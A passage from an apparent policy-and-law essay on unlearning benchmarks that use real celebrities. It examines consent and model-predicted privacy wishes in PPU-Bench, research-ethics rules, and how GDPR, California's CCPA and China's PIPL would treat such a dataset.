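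The requests can also concern someone else's life. One printed example asks about the illness of a famous person's parent, which the models had listed as a fact to forget. After unlearning with one method, the model named the wrong disease. The models selected this fact by predicting what the celebrity would want forgotten, and nobody considered the parent's wishes.

### How well models guess people's wishes

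Evidence from ordinary users suggests that models are poor at guessing an individual's privacy choices. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) had nine models predict how each of 1,000 real people had answered questions in five published studies, such as how often they shared personal identifiers with a chatbot. Most questions had four or five possible answers, and on a scale from 0 to 100, a guess within 15 points counted as correct.

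The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, even when given information about the person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the three models used to decide what Hendrix would want forgotten, was right 38.0% of the time with that information and 36.8% without it. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did little better. Without information about the person, the models tended to assume an average person, which was least accurate for people with the strongest privacy concerns.

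These results don't transfer directly to PPU-Bench. Deciding what to tell a chatbot is different from deciding which parts of a biography should disappear, and models have far more information about Hendrix than about a survey participant. But much of that information comes from journalists and biographers. Even though the survey participants had described their own attitudes, the models' predictions were wrong more often than right.

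Using three models instead of one helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

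where k is the number of models and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, three models would be worth about 1.7. The task was very different from speaking for a musician, so the figure is only a rough guide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, so better models would not necessarily make the vote more informative.

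Models might better predict what a person would want forgotten if they had evidence from that person. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) builds a written description of each user from their earlier privacy decisions and uses it to predict new ones. A few celebrities have left a comparable record. For example, a celebrity who has sued a newspaper over photographs of her children has given a fairly clear sign of what she wants, but a Wikipedia biography may mention the lawsuit only in passing or not at all.

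### What a guess can justify

Correctly guessing what someone would want forgotten is not the same as letting them decide, just as a neighbour who rightly believes you would lend him your car still has to ask before he takes it. People may choose oddly, change their minds or refuse to explain, and leaving them free to do so is part of the reason for letting them decide. PPU-Bench used simulated requests, although somebody could have asked most of the living people in it, or their agents.

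Even a guess about a person's wishes is some reason for caution, and here it counts against the benchmark. If three models predict that a singer would want a fact removed from a public model, that is some reason to think she would also object to seeing it in a public dataset, marked as something she would want removed. Guang and colleagues use the guess to build the test but don't consider what it implies about publishing the test. The guess also covers only deletion, and a person could want a model to forget her illness but still refuse to take part in research on how to do it.

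Researchers could apply a general standard instead of guessing what each person would want. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a paper on safety tests for multimodal models, treats exposing a public figure's private information as a breach of privacy if the information is undisclosed and irrelevant to the public interest. This standard suits Karsten's case better than simulating her wishes, since voters have an interest in the contract whatever she wants. But it doesn't protect someone whose illness is already on Wikipedia, because that information has been disclosed. A standard for benchmarks could drop the requirement that information be undisclosed and exclude any fact about health or family that has no bearing on the person's public role.

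### Proxy and presumed consent

Medical researchers have long worked with people who can't consent for themselves. A relative or legal guardian can give proxy consent for a patient with advanced dementia, for example. The proxy is usually supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, based on the patient's known values. Ethicists call this substituted judgment. If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the proxy considers the patient's best interests instead.

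The simulated requests resemble substituted judgment, because the models are supposed to choose as the person would. But a proxy decides only when the patient cannot, and most living celebrities can answer for themselves. A daughter who speaks for her father also knows him, has to live with the result and can withdraw him from the study if it upsets him, whereas a language model has no relationship with Hendrix and can't follow up on what happens to the data. His heirs would be a more natural choice, although they might care more about the value of his music than about the privacy he would have wanted.

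Presumed consent treats silence as agreement. In Wales, the law has regarded most adults as willing organ donors since 2015 unless they have said otherwise. Critics object that silence may mean only that someone never thought about it. But the authorities protect people by publicising the rule and letting anyone opt out. Someone who has never heard of PPU-Bench has not agreed to it by failing to complain.

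Researchers who rely on fame alone assume an even weaker kind of consent, in which the person accepted this use by becoming famous. This assumption is fairly plausible for reviews of an actor's films, which actors expect, but much less plausible for a dataset of questions about her health.

### What US research rules leave out

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with human subjects. It applies to research that participating federal agencies fund or conduct, and many universities follow it more widely. But much research on people falls outside it. According to the US health department's guide *The Concept of Non-exempt Human Subjects Research*, a project has to follow the rule only if it meets the legal definition of human subjects research and no exemption applies.

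Hendrix is not a human subject under the Common Rule because he is dead. According to the University of North Carolina's summary, *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, a human subject is "a living individual". Researchers can therefore use facts about a dead musician without his heirs' permission, even if the facts also concern living relatives.

Living celebrities meet that part of the definition, but public information about them gets little protection. When researchers do not interact with people, the rule covers only identifiable private information, and much of Wikipedia may not count as private. For any that does, Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* describes an exemption, Category 4, that lets researchers reuse identifiable private information without consent if it is publicly available. That condition is the same whether the facts concern someone's films or their breakdown.

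The exemption makes sense for historians, who could hardly write about a senator if they needed the senator's consent. But it depends on whether information is available, not on what researchers make from it. A US team could probably build something like PPU-Bench under the rule without the consent of anyone in it. The rule would not normally apply to Guang and colleagues, who work at institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong.

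*K-Bench* (2026) is an unlearning benchmark with 5,000 computer-generated people. According to its ethics statement, it needs no approval from an ethics board because it involves no human subjects. A benchmark of real celebrities might not need approval either, but that would be because the regulation doesn't count them as human subjects.

### What conferences require

The conferences where researchers publish this work have stricter rules on paper. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, researchers who build a dataset from real people's data should seek "the explicit consent of participants" or explain why they could not. Datasets should also expose as little personally identifiable information as possible, unless the people in them have given informed consent. These rules cover public as well as private data, so data is not exempt because it is on Wikipedia, though under the Common Rule that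 is nearly enough.

It is more natural to read the rule as requiring researchers to ask the people described on Wikipedia, or to explain why they could not. A defender could argue that these people are not participants in anything, but the rule covers public datasets, and few of those have participants in the ordinary sense, so on that reading it would rarely apply. The code requires researchers to explain why they were unable to ask, and "the data is public" explains only why they thought they had no need to. A team might reasonably answer that it wrote to 500 agents and heard back from 40.

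PPU-Bench doesn't specify who can decide what a famous person would want forgotten. The paper has a limitations section but no ethics statement. Guang and colleagues don't mention consent, notice to the people they profiled, or any way for those people to leave the dataset.

Enforcement depends largely on what authors report about themselves. NeurIPS has them complete a checklist, and the answers can be brief. *RA$^2$* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, answers the question about the ethics code with one sentence stating that the datasets are public and that no human subjects or sensitive personal data are involved. Reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review, but NeurIPS (2026) says that it does not publicly label flagged papers, and that the review becomes public only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to release it. Outsiders therefore can't easily learn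 whether reviewers have ever objected to a celebrity benchmark. The penalties are serious in principle, since NeurIPS (2026) warns in its handbook for authors that it may revoke a paper's publication status and inform the authors' institutions.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, also uses a checklist. In its ACL Rolling Review (2026) form, the ACL asks authors whether they discussed how they checked their data for information that names or identifies individuals, and what they did to anonymise it. Anonymising would defeat the purpose of most unlearning tests on celebrities. Kim and colleagues say they did not anonymise RWKU's public figures because the task requires naming specific people. That is a fair reason to keep the names, but it does not explain why the people had to be real, and Kim and colleagues also tested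 their method on invented authors.

An ACL paper can also appear without any discussion of ethics. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* tell reviewers that an ethics section is not mandatory and that its absence alone does not justify a full ethics review. The Responsible NLP checklists have become easier to inspect, however, because they have appeared as appendices to accepted papers since EMNLP 2025. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced this change and stated that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

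ICML, another large machine-learning conference, expects papers on human subjects to show that an ethics board approved the work or that it qualified for an exemption, and acknowledges that standards vary between countries and institutions. For celebrity benchmarks, meeting this requirement depends on the Common Rule or its equivalents elsewhere. A US team whose project qualifies for an exemption would meet it without contacting any of the celebrities.

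### Career facts and links

The easiest improvement is to leave out the facts that most need consent. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent's memory returns current or outdated information, names real people but uses only facts such as their employer, team, party, school or public office. It includes no pictures, contact details or writing by these people. The facts cover 2010 to 2020, and the researchers don't update them, so the dataset does not track anyone's later life. The researchers argue that they need real names because the failure they study concerns facts about named people and organisations.

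An unlearning benchmark could do much the same. To test partial removal, researchers could have a model forget one of a footballer's clubs and remember the others. Like PPU-Bench, this would require the model to separate facts about the same person. But career facts may behave differently from the facts people want removed. A club appears in thousands of match reports and an illness perhaps in two interviews, and models have more trouble forgetting facts that appear often in their training data. To test rarely mentioned facts, it would be better to include a few mentions of invented people's illnesses in a model's pre-training data than to use a real person's medical history.

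Researchers can publish links to photographs instead of copies, as Chew and colleagues plan to do for copyright reasons. Links also give the people pictured some protection. If a website takes down a photograph of Velling at her request, the link stops working and later users of the benchmark can't get the picture from it. Links would also have suited the project by Guang and colleagues, who collected four pictures of each person, partly from an image search. The scientific drawback is that as links break, two teams that use the benchmark a year apart may test on different pictures. Links also don't help with copies that someone has already downloaded, and a list of links filed under names still makes it easy to collect pictures of a person's face.

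### Notice and a way out

A team that wants to include facts beyond a person's career could tell the people on its list and let them refuse. It would write to each person's agent or office, describe the project, include the questions about that person and allow a couple of months for a reply. It would replace anyone who objected with the next name in the ranking. The team has to do this before publication because it can't recall copies afterwards, as MS-Celeb-1M showed.

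Sending five hundred letters to ask permission would add little work to a project that already checks profiles and photographs by hand. Refusals would do little harm to the science or the public, since another famous person would work just as well, and chatbots would still have information about Karsten's contract if she left the project. A study of whether unlearning could hide political scandals would be an exception, because it might need politicians who would rather not appear in it, and researchers shouldn't need a politician's permission to study her conduct in office.

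When researchers write to ask a famous person's permission, a lack of reply doesn't show that the person agrees. An agent may throw the letter away, and some people on a list of the most famous of all time have no agent because they are dead. An unanswered letter still seems enough for questions about a novelist's prizes, but researchers should leave out questions about her health unless they receive permission.

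### Asking volunteers

Consenting volunteers would solve more of the problem than any other design, and researchers may need fewer of them than PPU-Bench's size suggests. The PULSE experiments used 20 celebrities as forgetting targets, and Kim and colleagues tested their method on ten of the people in RWKU. A team could plausibly find 20 willing authors, athletes or academics about whom a model can answer questions, even if they are not among the most famous people in the world.

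Volunteers could also say what they want forgotten. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) introduces WikiMem, a tool for measuring which facts about an individual a model has memorised, so that developers can build a forget set for that person's request. A volunteer could review the facts WikiMem finds and mark those she wants removed. The researchers could keep her choices private and publish only the scores, but other teams would then have to send them their models or methods for testing.

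Researchers can also base fictional scenarios on things real people want forgotten. For *What should AI forget?* (2026), a study of memory in AI assistants, researchers asked participants to describe something they had wanted an assistant to forget. The researchers then wrote a fictional scenario that kept the type of information and the reason for forgetting it but left out identifying details and the participant's sensitive content. Fifteen people tried the resulting designs and could skip questions or stop at any time. An unlearning team could use the same approach to give invented actors the kinds of requests that real actors make.

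Volunteers are unlikely to be typical, because people who guard their privacy most closely will tend not to take part. The requests a team collects may therefore be milder than those a company would receive. Researchers could partly correct for this by interviewing lawyers or privacy organisations that handle erasure requests, without learning who made them.

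## Data protection law and research on famous people

In the European Union, researchers probably have a legal duty to write to the people in a benchmark. California law mostly lets researchers use facts that the press has already reported. Chinese law lets famous people refuse the use of their information, but it is vague about much else.

Suppose a team compiles a benchmark of 200 living celebrities, with 60 text questions about each. Most questions are about careers and families, but 30 of the celebrities also have a few about their health, including one about Mara Velling's bowel cancer. The team takes the facts from Wikipedia, tests unlearning methods on a downloaded model, and puts the questions online. The law that applies depends mainly on where the team works, so imagine three versions of the team: a private research institute in Berlin, an AI company in Los Angeles and a university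 laboratory in Beijing.

### Published facts are still personal data in Europe

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It makes no exception for famous people or for facts that are already public. In 2008, under an earlier law with the same definition, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data protection law covers a file even if it contains only material that the media have already published. The case concerned two Finnish companies that had taken official tax records, which anyone in Finland may inspect, and republished the income of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper and by text message.

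Jin and colleagues inferred that RWKU raises no privacy concerns because its facts are on Wikipedia. The Berlin institute could not rely on that inference, because data protection law applies even to facts from a public source. The public source does help later, when the institute has to show that its use of the facts is fair. Inventing facts about a real person would not take the project outside the law either, since a false statement about Stephen King's birthplace still relates to King.

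The GDPR applies to the Berlin institute wherever the celebrities live. It would apply to the Beijing laboratory only if the laboratory offered goods or services to people in the EU or monitored their behaviour there, and copying some Wikipedia pages once probably doesn't count as monitoring. But a researcher in Paris who downloads the Beijing laboratory's benchmark has to comply with the GDPR when she uses it.

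The GDPR mostly doesn't cover dead people and leaves their protection to each country. Denmark protects their data for ten years after death. A European team could therefore use data about Jimi Hendrix or Abraham Lincoln without needing a lawful basis. But if a dead musician had a hereditary disease, a question about it may also reveal something about his living daughter, who has her own rights under the GDPR.

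### Finding a lawful basis

Anyone who handles personal data under the GDPR needs one of six legal grounds. Three could suit a benchmark: consent, a task in the public interest that a law assigns to the researchers, and "legitimate interests". The last allows data use that is necessary for a legitimate purpose, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. State universities usually have to rely on the public-interest ground, because public authorities can't invoke legitimate interests for their official work. A private institute would probably choose legitimate interests.

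The best guide to how regulators would judge that choice is the draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities. The draft was open for public comment until 25 June 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). The board accepts that research can be a legitimate interest, even when a company does it for profit, and that researchers can often give this interest significant weight against the interests of the people they study.

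To get this favourable treatment, a project has to be genuine research. The board lists six signs of this, including a systematic method, qualified and independent researchers, and results that others can check. An unlearning benchmark with a published paper would easily show most of them, but it might not meet the ethical standards of its field, which is another of the signs. A team that ignored the consent rule in the NeurIPS code would weaken its legal position as well as its ethical one.

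Necessity is the harder part of the test. Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to avoid identifying anyone if they can achieve their purpose that way. The EDPB interprets this to mean that researchers should use anonymous data if they can, coded data if they can't, and data that directly identifies people only where this is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Coded data wouldn't work in an unlearning test, because the model's information about Velling is tied to her name. So the Berlin institute has to explain why it needs real people when TOFU and FAME use invented ones.

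The institute can reasonably defend using real people in some experiments, because models forget pre-trained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. That could justify including the names and a set of career facts, but it hardly justifies the questions about health, because the institute could study the same methods without them.

The EDPB is wary of the further step of publishing the questions. In a footnote, it writes that publishing data that directly identifies people without their consent is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as when political scientists publish data on politicians and other public figures. That example would fit a benchmark about senators' votes much better than one about singers' schools.

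### Health facts and what people make public themselves

Special category data gets stricter protection, and the category is wide. In 2003 the Court of Justice decided that a Swedish woman had published health data when she mentioned on a web page that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. In 2022 it held that the name of a person's spouse can count, because it may reveal the person's sexual orientation. A benchmark with questions about whom people married can therefore contain special category data, even if it has no medical questions.

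Researchers may not use such data at all unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The second is more tempting for a benchmark about famous people because so much about them is already public, but it depends on who made the data public. According to the EDPB, researchers have to establish that the person intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the data available to everyone. An influencer's post about her own illness may meet that standard, but a photograph posted by a friend does not.

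Velling's cancer probably qualifies, because she chose to tell a magazine about it. Suppose the benchmark also includes a footballer whose depression became known when a hospital employee talked to a newspaper. European law treats the two illnesses differently, even though Wikipedia may report them in the same tone and a language model that turns articles into questions would treat them alike. If Velling also told the magazine that her mother had died of the same disease, the GDPR doesn't cover the mother, because she is dead. If the mother were alive, Velling's interview wouldn't count as the mother's own decision to make her illness public. The question in PPU-Bench about a parent's illness would raise the same problem if the parent were alive.

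The privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay, objected to how Facebook's parent company, Meta, used data about him for advertising. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), his statement did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation that it had obtained outside the platform. The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made his sexual orientation public, but left that question to the Austrian Supreme Court, as SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* explains.

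The case concerned advertising, which judges are likely to treat less generously than research. But the EDPB applies the same principle to researchers in its draft, writing that a person who makes one piece of sensitive data public has not made other data of the same kind public. If a tabloid later reports that Velling's cancer has returned, the institute can't use her old interview to justify a question about the relapse.

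The institute therefore has to trace each health fact to its origin, which Wikipedia's footnotes make feasible for 30 people. It could keep facts from an interview or a memoir and drop those from a leak or an unnamed source. The checks that Jin and colleagues and Guang and colleagues describe cover accuracy and format, not where a fact came from.

The GDPR also lets each country allow research on sensitive data without consent, subject to safeguards. German federal law does so if the research needs the data and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. Research using the footballer's depression seems unlikely to meet this test, given the alternatives. Under the same section of the German law, researchers may publish personal data only with consent, or where this is indispensable for presenting findings about events of contemporary history.

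Read literally, the German rule would stop the Berlin institute from posting its benchmark without permission from all 200 celebrities, because a list of quiz questions doesn't present findings about contemporary history. The section of the law containing this rule begins with sensitive data, so a court might apply the rule only to the questions about health. Until a court does so, it would be more cautious to share the questions only with researchers who accept conditions on their use.

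### Telling the people on the list

When researchers get personal data from a source other than the people it describes, Article 14 of the GDPR requires them to notify those people within a month at most. They must say who they are, what they are doing with the data, on what legal ground, where they got it and what rights people have. They do not have to notify people individually if doing so is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort", and the article mentions research as a field where this may happen.

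The EDPB wants researchers to read the exception narrowly. Its examples are national registries of patients or pupils, long-outdated contact details, and datasets more than ten years old. It adds that a large number of people does not justify using the exception if researchers can easily and lawfully obtain their contact details. Most of the celebrities in the benchmark have agents, publishers or clubs whose addresses are online.

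So the Berlin institute would very probably have to write to them. A team with thousands of people in its dataset, as in RETURN, would have a stronger case for not writing to each one, and the case for not notifying every relative in every biography would be stronger still. Even then, the EDPB expects researchers to put the information on a website or advertise it where the people concerned might see it. The board also allows researchers not to notify people when doing so would ruin the study. One of its examples is research on suspected child abuse, where the suspects would object if they knew. An unlearning test doesn't fit this exception because it works just as well when the celebrity knows about it.

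Researchers must also give notice of personal data they create about people. A label marking a fact as something a singer would probably want forgotten, like the labels in PPU-Bench, is new personal data about the singer, even when the fact itself came from Wikipedia.

### The exemption for academic expression

These rules would leave little room for an unauthorised biography, so Article 85 of the GDPR requires each country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and "academic, artistic or literary expression". Countries may exempt such work from most of the regulation, including the rules on lawful basis, sensitive data, notice and erasure.

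Member states have used this power very differently. Ireland exempts academic expression from most of the rules where compliance would be incompatible with its purpose. Germany has used the power mainly to exempt the press and broadcasters. The institute might therefore have considerably fewer duties if it moved from Berlin to Dublin.

A paper reporting benchmark results is clearly academic expression, but it is uncertain whether the benchmark itself is. The dataset is more like a measuring instrument, and the researchers who built it aren't trying to tell anyone anything about Velling. However, in the Finnish tax case the Court of Justice interpreted journalism broadly, as any activity whose object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, and a court could interpret academic expression just as broadly. The court would still have to decide whether the exemption was necessary.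 A benchmark team would struggle to show this because, unlike a biographer, it can usually replace one person with another.

### Objections and erasure

Suppose Velling gets the letter and wants her name removed. She can object to the research on grounds relating to her own situation, such as the distress of seeing her illness used as test material. The institute may refuse if its work is necessary for a task in the public interest, and the EDPB accepts that a private body's legitimate interest can coincide with a public one. If the institute has no good reason to refuse, she can also demand that it erase her data.

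The right to be forgotten has an exception for research, but only where erasure is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing Velling would not do either, because 199 other people would remain in the benchmark. The institute's best argument would be that earlier results become harder to reproduce whenever the list changes. That is a real problem for science, but the institute could address it by reporting scores for both old and new methods on the remaining people. If the institute has already published her data, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data that she wants it erased, though it can't make them comply if they work outside the EU.

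Fame can count against a person in some disputes about erasure. The leading case is the Court of Justice's 2014 judgment in *Google Spain*. Mario Costeja González, a little-known Spaniard, complained that a search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts, which he had settled years earlier. The Court ruled that Google could have to remove the links even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and could keep them online. It held that a person's rights generally override both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name. It made an exception for cases where the public's interest in access outweighs those rights for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life.

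The exception reflects the argument that voters need facts about people in power, and it protects the record of a minister such as Karsten. It is less certain that the exception covers actors. In guidance after the judgment, the EU's privacy regulators gave politicians, senior officials and business people as typical examples of people with a role in public life. They also wrote that some information about public figures, such as their health or family, is genuinely private and should not normally appear in search results.

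*Google Spain* therefore gives the institute little help against Velling. The Court let a public role outweigh privacy because the public has an interest in finding information about people in such roles, and deleting her from a benchmark would not stop anyone from finding it. Her public role would be a much better argument against removing information about her films from a chatbot.

### Does the model itself hold personal data?

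Besides the benchmark, the institute has a copy of a language model that can answer questions about Velling. If the model itself holds personal data, people can in principle demand that its developer change it, and unlearning is one way to comply. If it doesn't, their rights cover only the system's inputs and outputs, and the developer might only need to add a filter. Lawyers therefore face a version of a question engineers disagree on, whether to remove information from a model or only suppress it.

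Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the narrower view in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that training turns the relations between tokens into parameters, so nobody could open the model file and find a record about Velling. It concluded that storing a language model is not processing of personal data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, people can still request information, deletion or correction for the system's inputs and outputs.

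The EDPB disagreed that December in its Opinion 28/2024, which held that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" and that regulators must decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model is anonymous only if the probability of extracting personal data from it directly and the probability of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. The opinion also mentions unlearning as something developers might assess when people complain that a model has memorised their data.

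Germany's regulators disagree. The federal authority, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation in July 2025 by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

A benchmark such as RWKU is built from questions about named famous people that a model is known to answer. Under the EDPB's test, those answers are strong evidence that the probability of obtaining personal data through queries is not insignificant. The Hamburg authority could reply that a correct answer shows only what the system outputs. But researchers have recovered answers after a filter or a trained refusal was added, which suggests that the information survives in the parameters in some form. The EDPB's view seems to fit that evidence better, although neither document binds the courts.

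### A public figure's wrong date of birth

In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for Schrems. His fame explains why ChatGPT attempted an answer, and his real date of birth was presumably easy to find, but neither fact reduced his rights under the GDPR. The regulation requires personal data to be accurate, and lets anyone have errors corrected and find out what data an organisation holds about them. In its complaint, noyb accused OpenAI of failing on both accuracy and access.

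OpenAI answered that it could block information on prompts that contained his name, but could not stop the wrong date without also blocking everything else. In May 2024, a European Data Protection Board (EDPB) task force on ChatGPT rejected that kind of defence, writing that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as reported in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

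The complaint has nonetheless produced no correction order. noyb filed it in Austria, and in September 2024 the Austrian authority passed it to the Irish one, which supervises OpenAI in the EU. It was still pending in late 2025, a year and a half after filing. A celebrity who complained about a benchmark could well wait as long.

The GDPR's accuracy requirement also poses a difficulty for methods that train a model on false biographies. Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so a biography that researchers clearly label as false and use only to test a method may comply, at least while the label stays attached.

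### Changes under negotiation in the EU

Some of these rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Three of its changes to the GDPR could affect benchmark teams. They would narrow the definition of personal data, add an article on legitimate interests in AI, and define scientific research.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Facts about named celebrities would have been personal data under the proposed definition too.

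The article on AI matters more, and the member states seem to have changed their minds about it. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed it. By October they had approved a version. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the result "a digital expropriation of Europeans". His organisation is campaigning against the text and argues that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking. It acknowledges that people would keep their right to object, but considers this an empty safeguard. White describes the text more mildly and mentions safeguards for training data and sensitive data. On either account, the Berlin institute would find it easier to claim a legitimate interest, but it would still have to deal with the rules on health facts and notice.

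The definition of research has attracted less attention. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that it would be the GDPR's first definition of research, and that other EU laws might come to rely on it. The presidency of the Council of the EU based its own version on principles such as independence, method and contribution to the public interest, and partly on the EDPB's draft guidelines. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, Science Europe welcomes the progress but asks for the definition to include exploratory work and attempts to reproduce earlier results. This matters to unlearning teams because much of their work with old benchmarks consists of rerunning them.

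None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had not settled its position by late October. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the members on privacy. In late November, Science Europe still described the negotiations between the EU institutions as upcoming.

### California

The company in Los Angeles would start from the opposite presumption. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information, along with lawfully obtained, truthful information of public concern. Publicly available information includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person or "widely distributed media" have lawfully made available to the general public.

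The reference to the media matters a great deal for the 30 celebrities with health questions. In Berlin, the institute could use Velling's cancer but not the footballer's depression, because only she had chosen to reveal her illness. In Los Angeles, the company could probably use both, since national newspapers reported them. The footballer could argue that the hospital employee broke the law, so nobody had lawfully made the diagnosis available. But the company needs only a reasonable basis for believing that someone had, and the diagnosis having been on Wikipedia for years, with a newspaper cited as the source, may well provide one. The Act also excludes publicly available information from its category of sensitive personal information, which includes health.

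The Act is narrower in other ways. It protects only Californian residents and binds only for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above about $26.6 million. It would not apply to a university that built the same benchmark. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so it does not cover a copy of a Wikipedia article. The Act does not require the company to write to the 200 celebrities about publicly available facts.

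Hamburg and the EDPB disagree about whether AI models can contain personal data, but California has answered the question by statute. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, was dismayed by the Hamburg paper. She told Bloomberg Tax it was "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data.

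AB 1008 changes less for celebrities than it seems to, because the form in which a company stores a fact doesn't matter if the fact is public. Stephen King, for example, could not use the law to make a company remove facts about his books from a model. A private person whose address a model has memorised has more to gain, although the limits on deletion still apply if the company did not get the address from her.

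If a chatbot gave the wrong date of birth for a Californian actor, the company could hardly call the date publicly available, because neither the actor nor any newspaper had published it, and it would not be truthful information of public concern. The Act also gives people a right to have inaccurate information corrected. Unlike the right to deletion, this right does not depend on where the business got the information. An actor in Schrems's position might therefore have a claim, at least if a court agreed that a model "maintains" a date that it produces only when someone asks, which the text of the Act doesn't settle.

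### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is broadly similar to the GDPR. It covers information about any identifiable person, famous or not, and requires a legal ground for using it. As written, the law applies to any handling of personal information inside China, so an American singer in the Beijing laboratory's benchmark formally has the same rights as a Chinese one.

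The law has no legitimate interests ground and no general exemption for research, but Article 27 allows an organisation to handle public information "within a reasonable scope" if the person disclosed it or someone else lawfully did. This does not apply if the person clearly refuses. The organisation needs consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

Most of the questions in the benchmark would fit under Article 27. Listing a novelist's prizes in a file seems a reasonable use of those facts and is very unlikely to have a major effect on her. However, the law does not define a reasonable scope, and one could argue that an open dataset for testing software falls outside it when the facts were published to inform readers.

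The right to refuse is stronger than its European counterpart in one respect, because it doesn't require a reason. The Beijing laboratory would have to stop using the disclosed facts once Velling clearly refused, while she would have to give the Berlin institute grounds that relate to her own situation. Before the law took effect, Chinese courts disagreed about whether companies that republished court judgments had to stop when a person named in one objected. A court in Suzhou held that a company had to take a judgment down once the man named in it asked, while a court in Beijing let another company continue. Article 27 adopts the Suzhou court's position.

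A public figure can refuse only if she knows about the benchmark. The law generally requires an organisation to tell people before it handles their information. Unlike the GDPR, the law has no exception for cases where telling them would take disproportionate effort. It is unclear how this duty applies to public facts about strangers.

It is harder to tell whether the law requires consent to use health information. Article 28 classes medical information as sensitive and allows its use only for a specific purpose, when sufficiently necessary, and under strict protection. Article 29 requires separate consent, given for that particular use rather than as part of a general agreement. But under Article 13, an organisation doesn't need consent if another legal ground applies, such as the reasonable use of information that is already public. On one reading, the laboratory may use information about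 Velling's cancer without asking her, because she disclosed it. On another, the rules on sensitive information are special protections that a general provision can't remove. Even on the first reading, the laboratory must show why it needs information about her illness in particular, and carry out an impact assessment before it starts.

Releasing the dataset raises the same problem. Under Article 25, an organisation needs separate consent to disclose the personal information it handles. Article 27 presumably relaxes this rule, since it would be strange if nobody could repeat what Wikipedia already shows, but the law doesn't specify how the two articles interact.

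Chinese law protects dead people's personal information more than European law does. Close relatives may ask to see, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise before death. Hendrix's close relatives could in theory make such a request to a laboratory in Beijing about PPU-Bench, but they would have no such right against a laboratory in Berlin.

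Part of the PPU-Bench team works in Hong Kong, which has its own privacy ordinance. The ordinance protects only living people, and it lets researchers use personal data for a new purpose without consent if they use it only for research and publish results that do not identify anyone. Average scores would meet the second condition, but a public file of questions that name people would meet it only if a court did not consider the file a result of the research.

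The table compares the three versions of the team.

| Team | What it may do | What it must do | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private institute in Berlin | Use career facts if the test needs real names; use health facts that the people deliberately made public themselves, if the test needs them | Have a lawful basis, notify the people on the list, adopt safeguards and respond to objections | Whether German law requires consent to publish the questions; whether a benchmark is academic expression; whether the model holds personal data; what the Digital Omnibus will change |
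| AI company in Los Angeles | Use facts that the people or widely distributed media have lawfully made public, including facts about health | Very little for public facts; correct inaccurate information that the Act covers | Whether a leaked diagnosis counts as lawfully public; whether a false statement by a model gives a right to correction |
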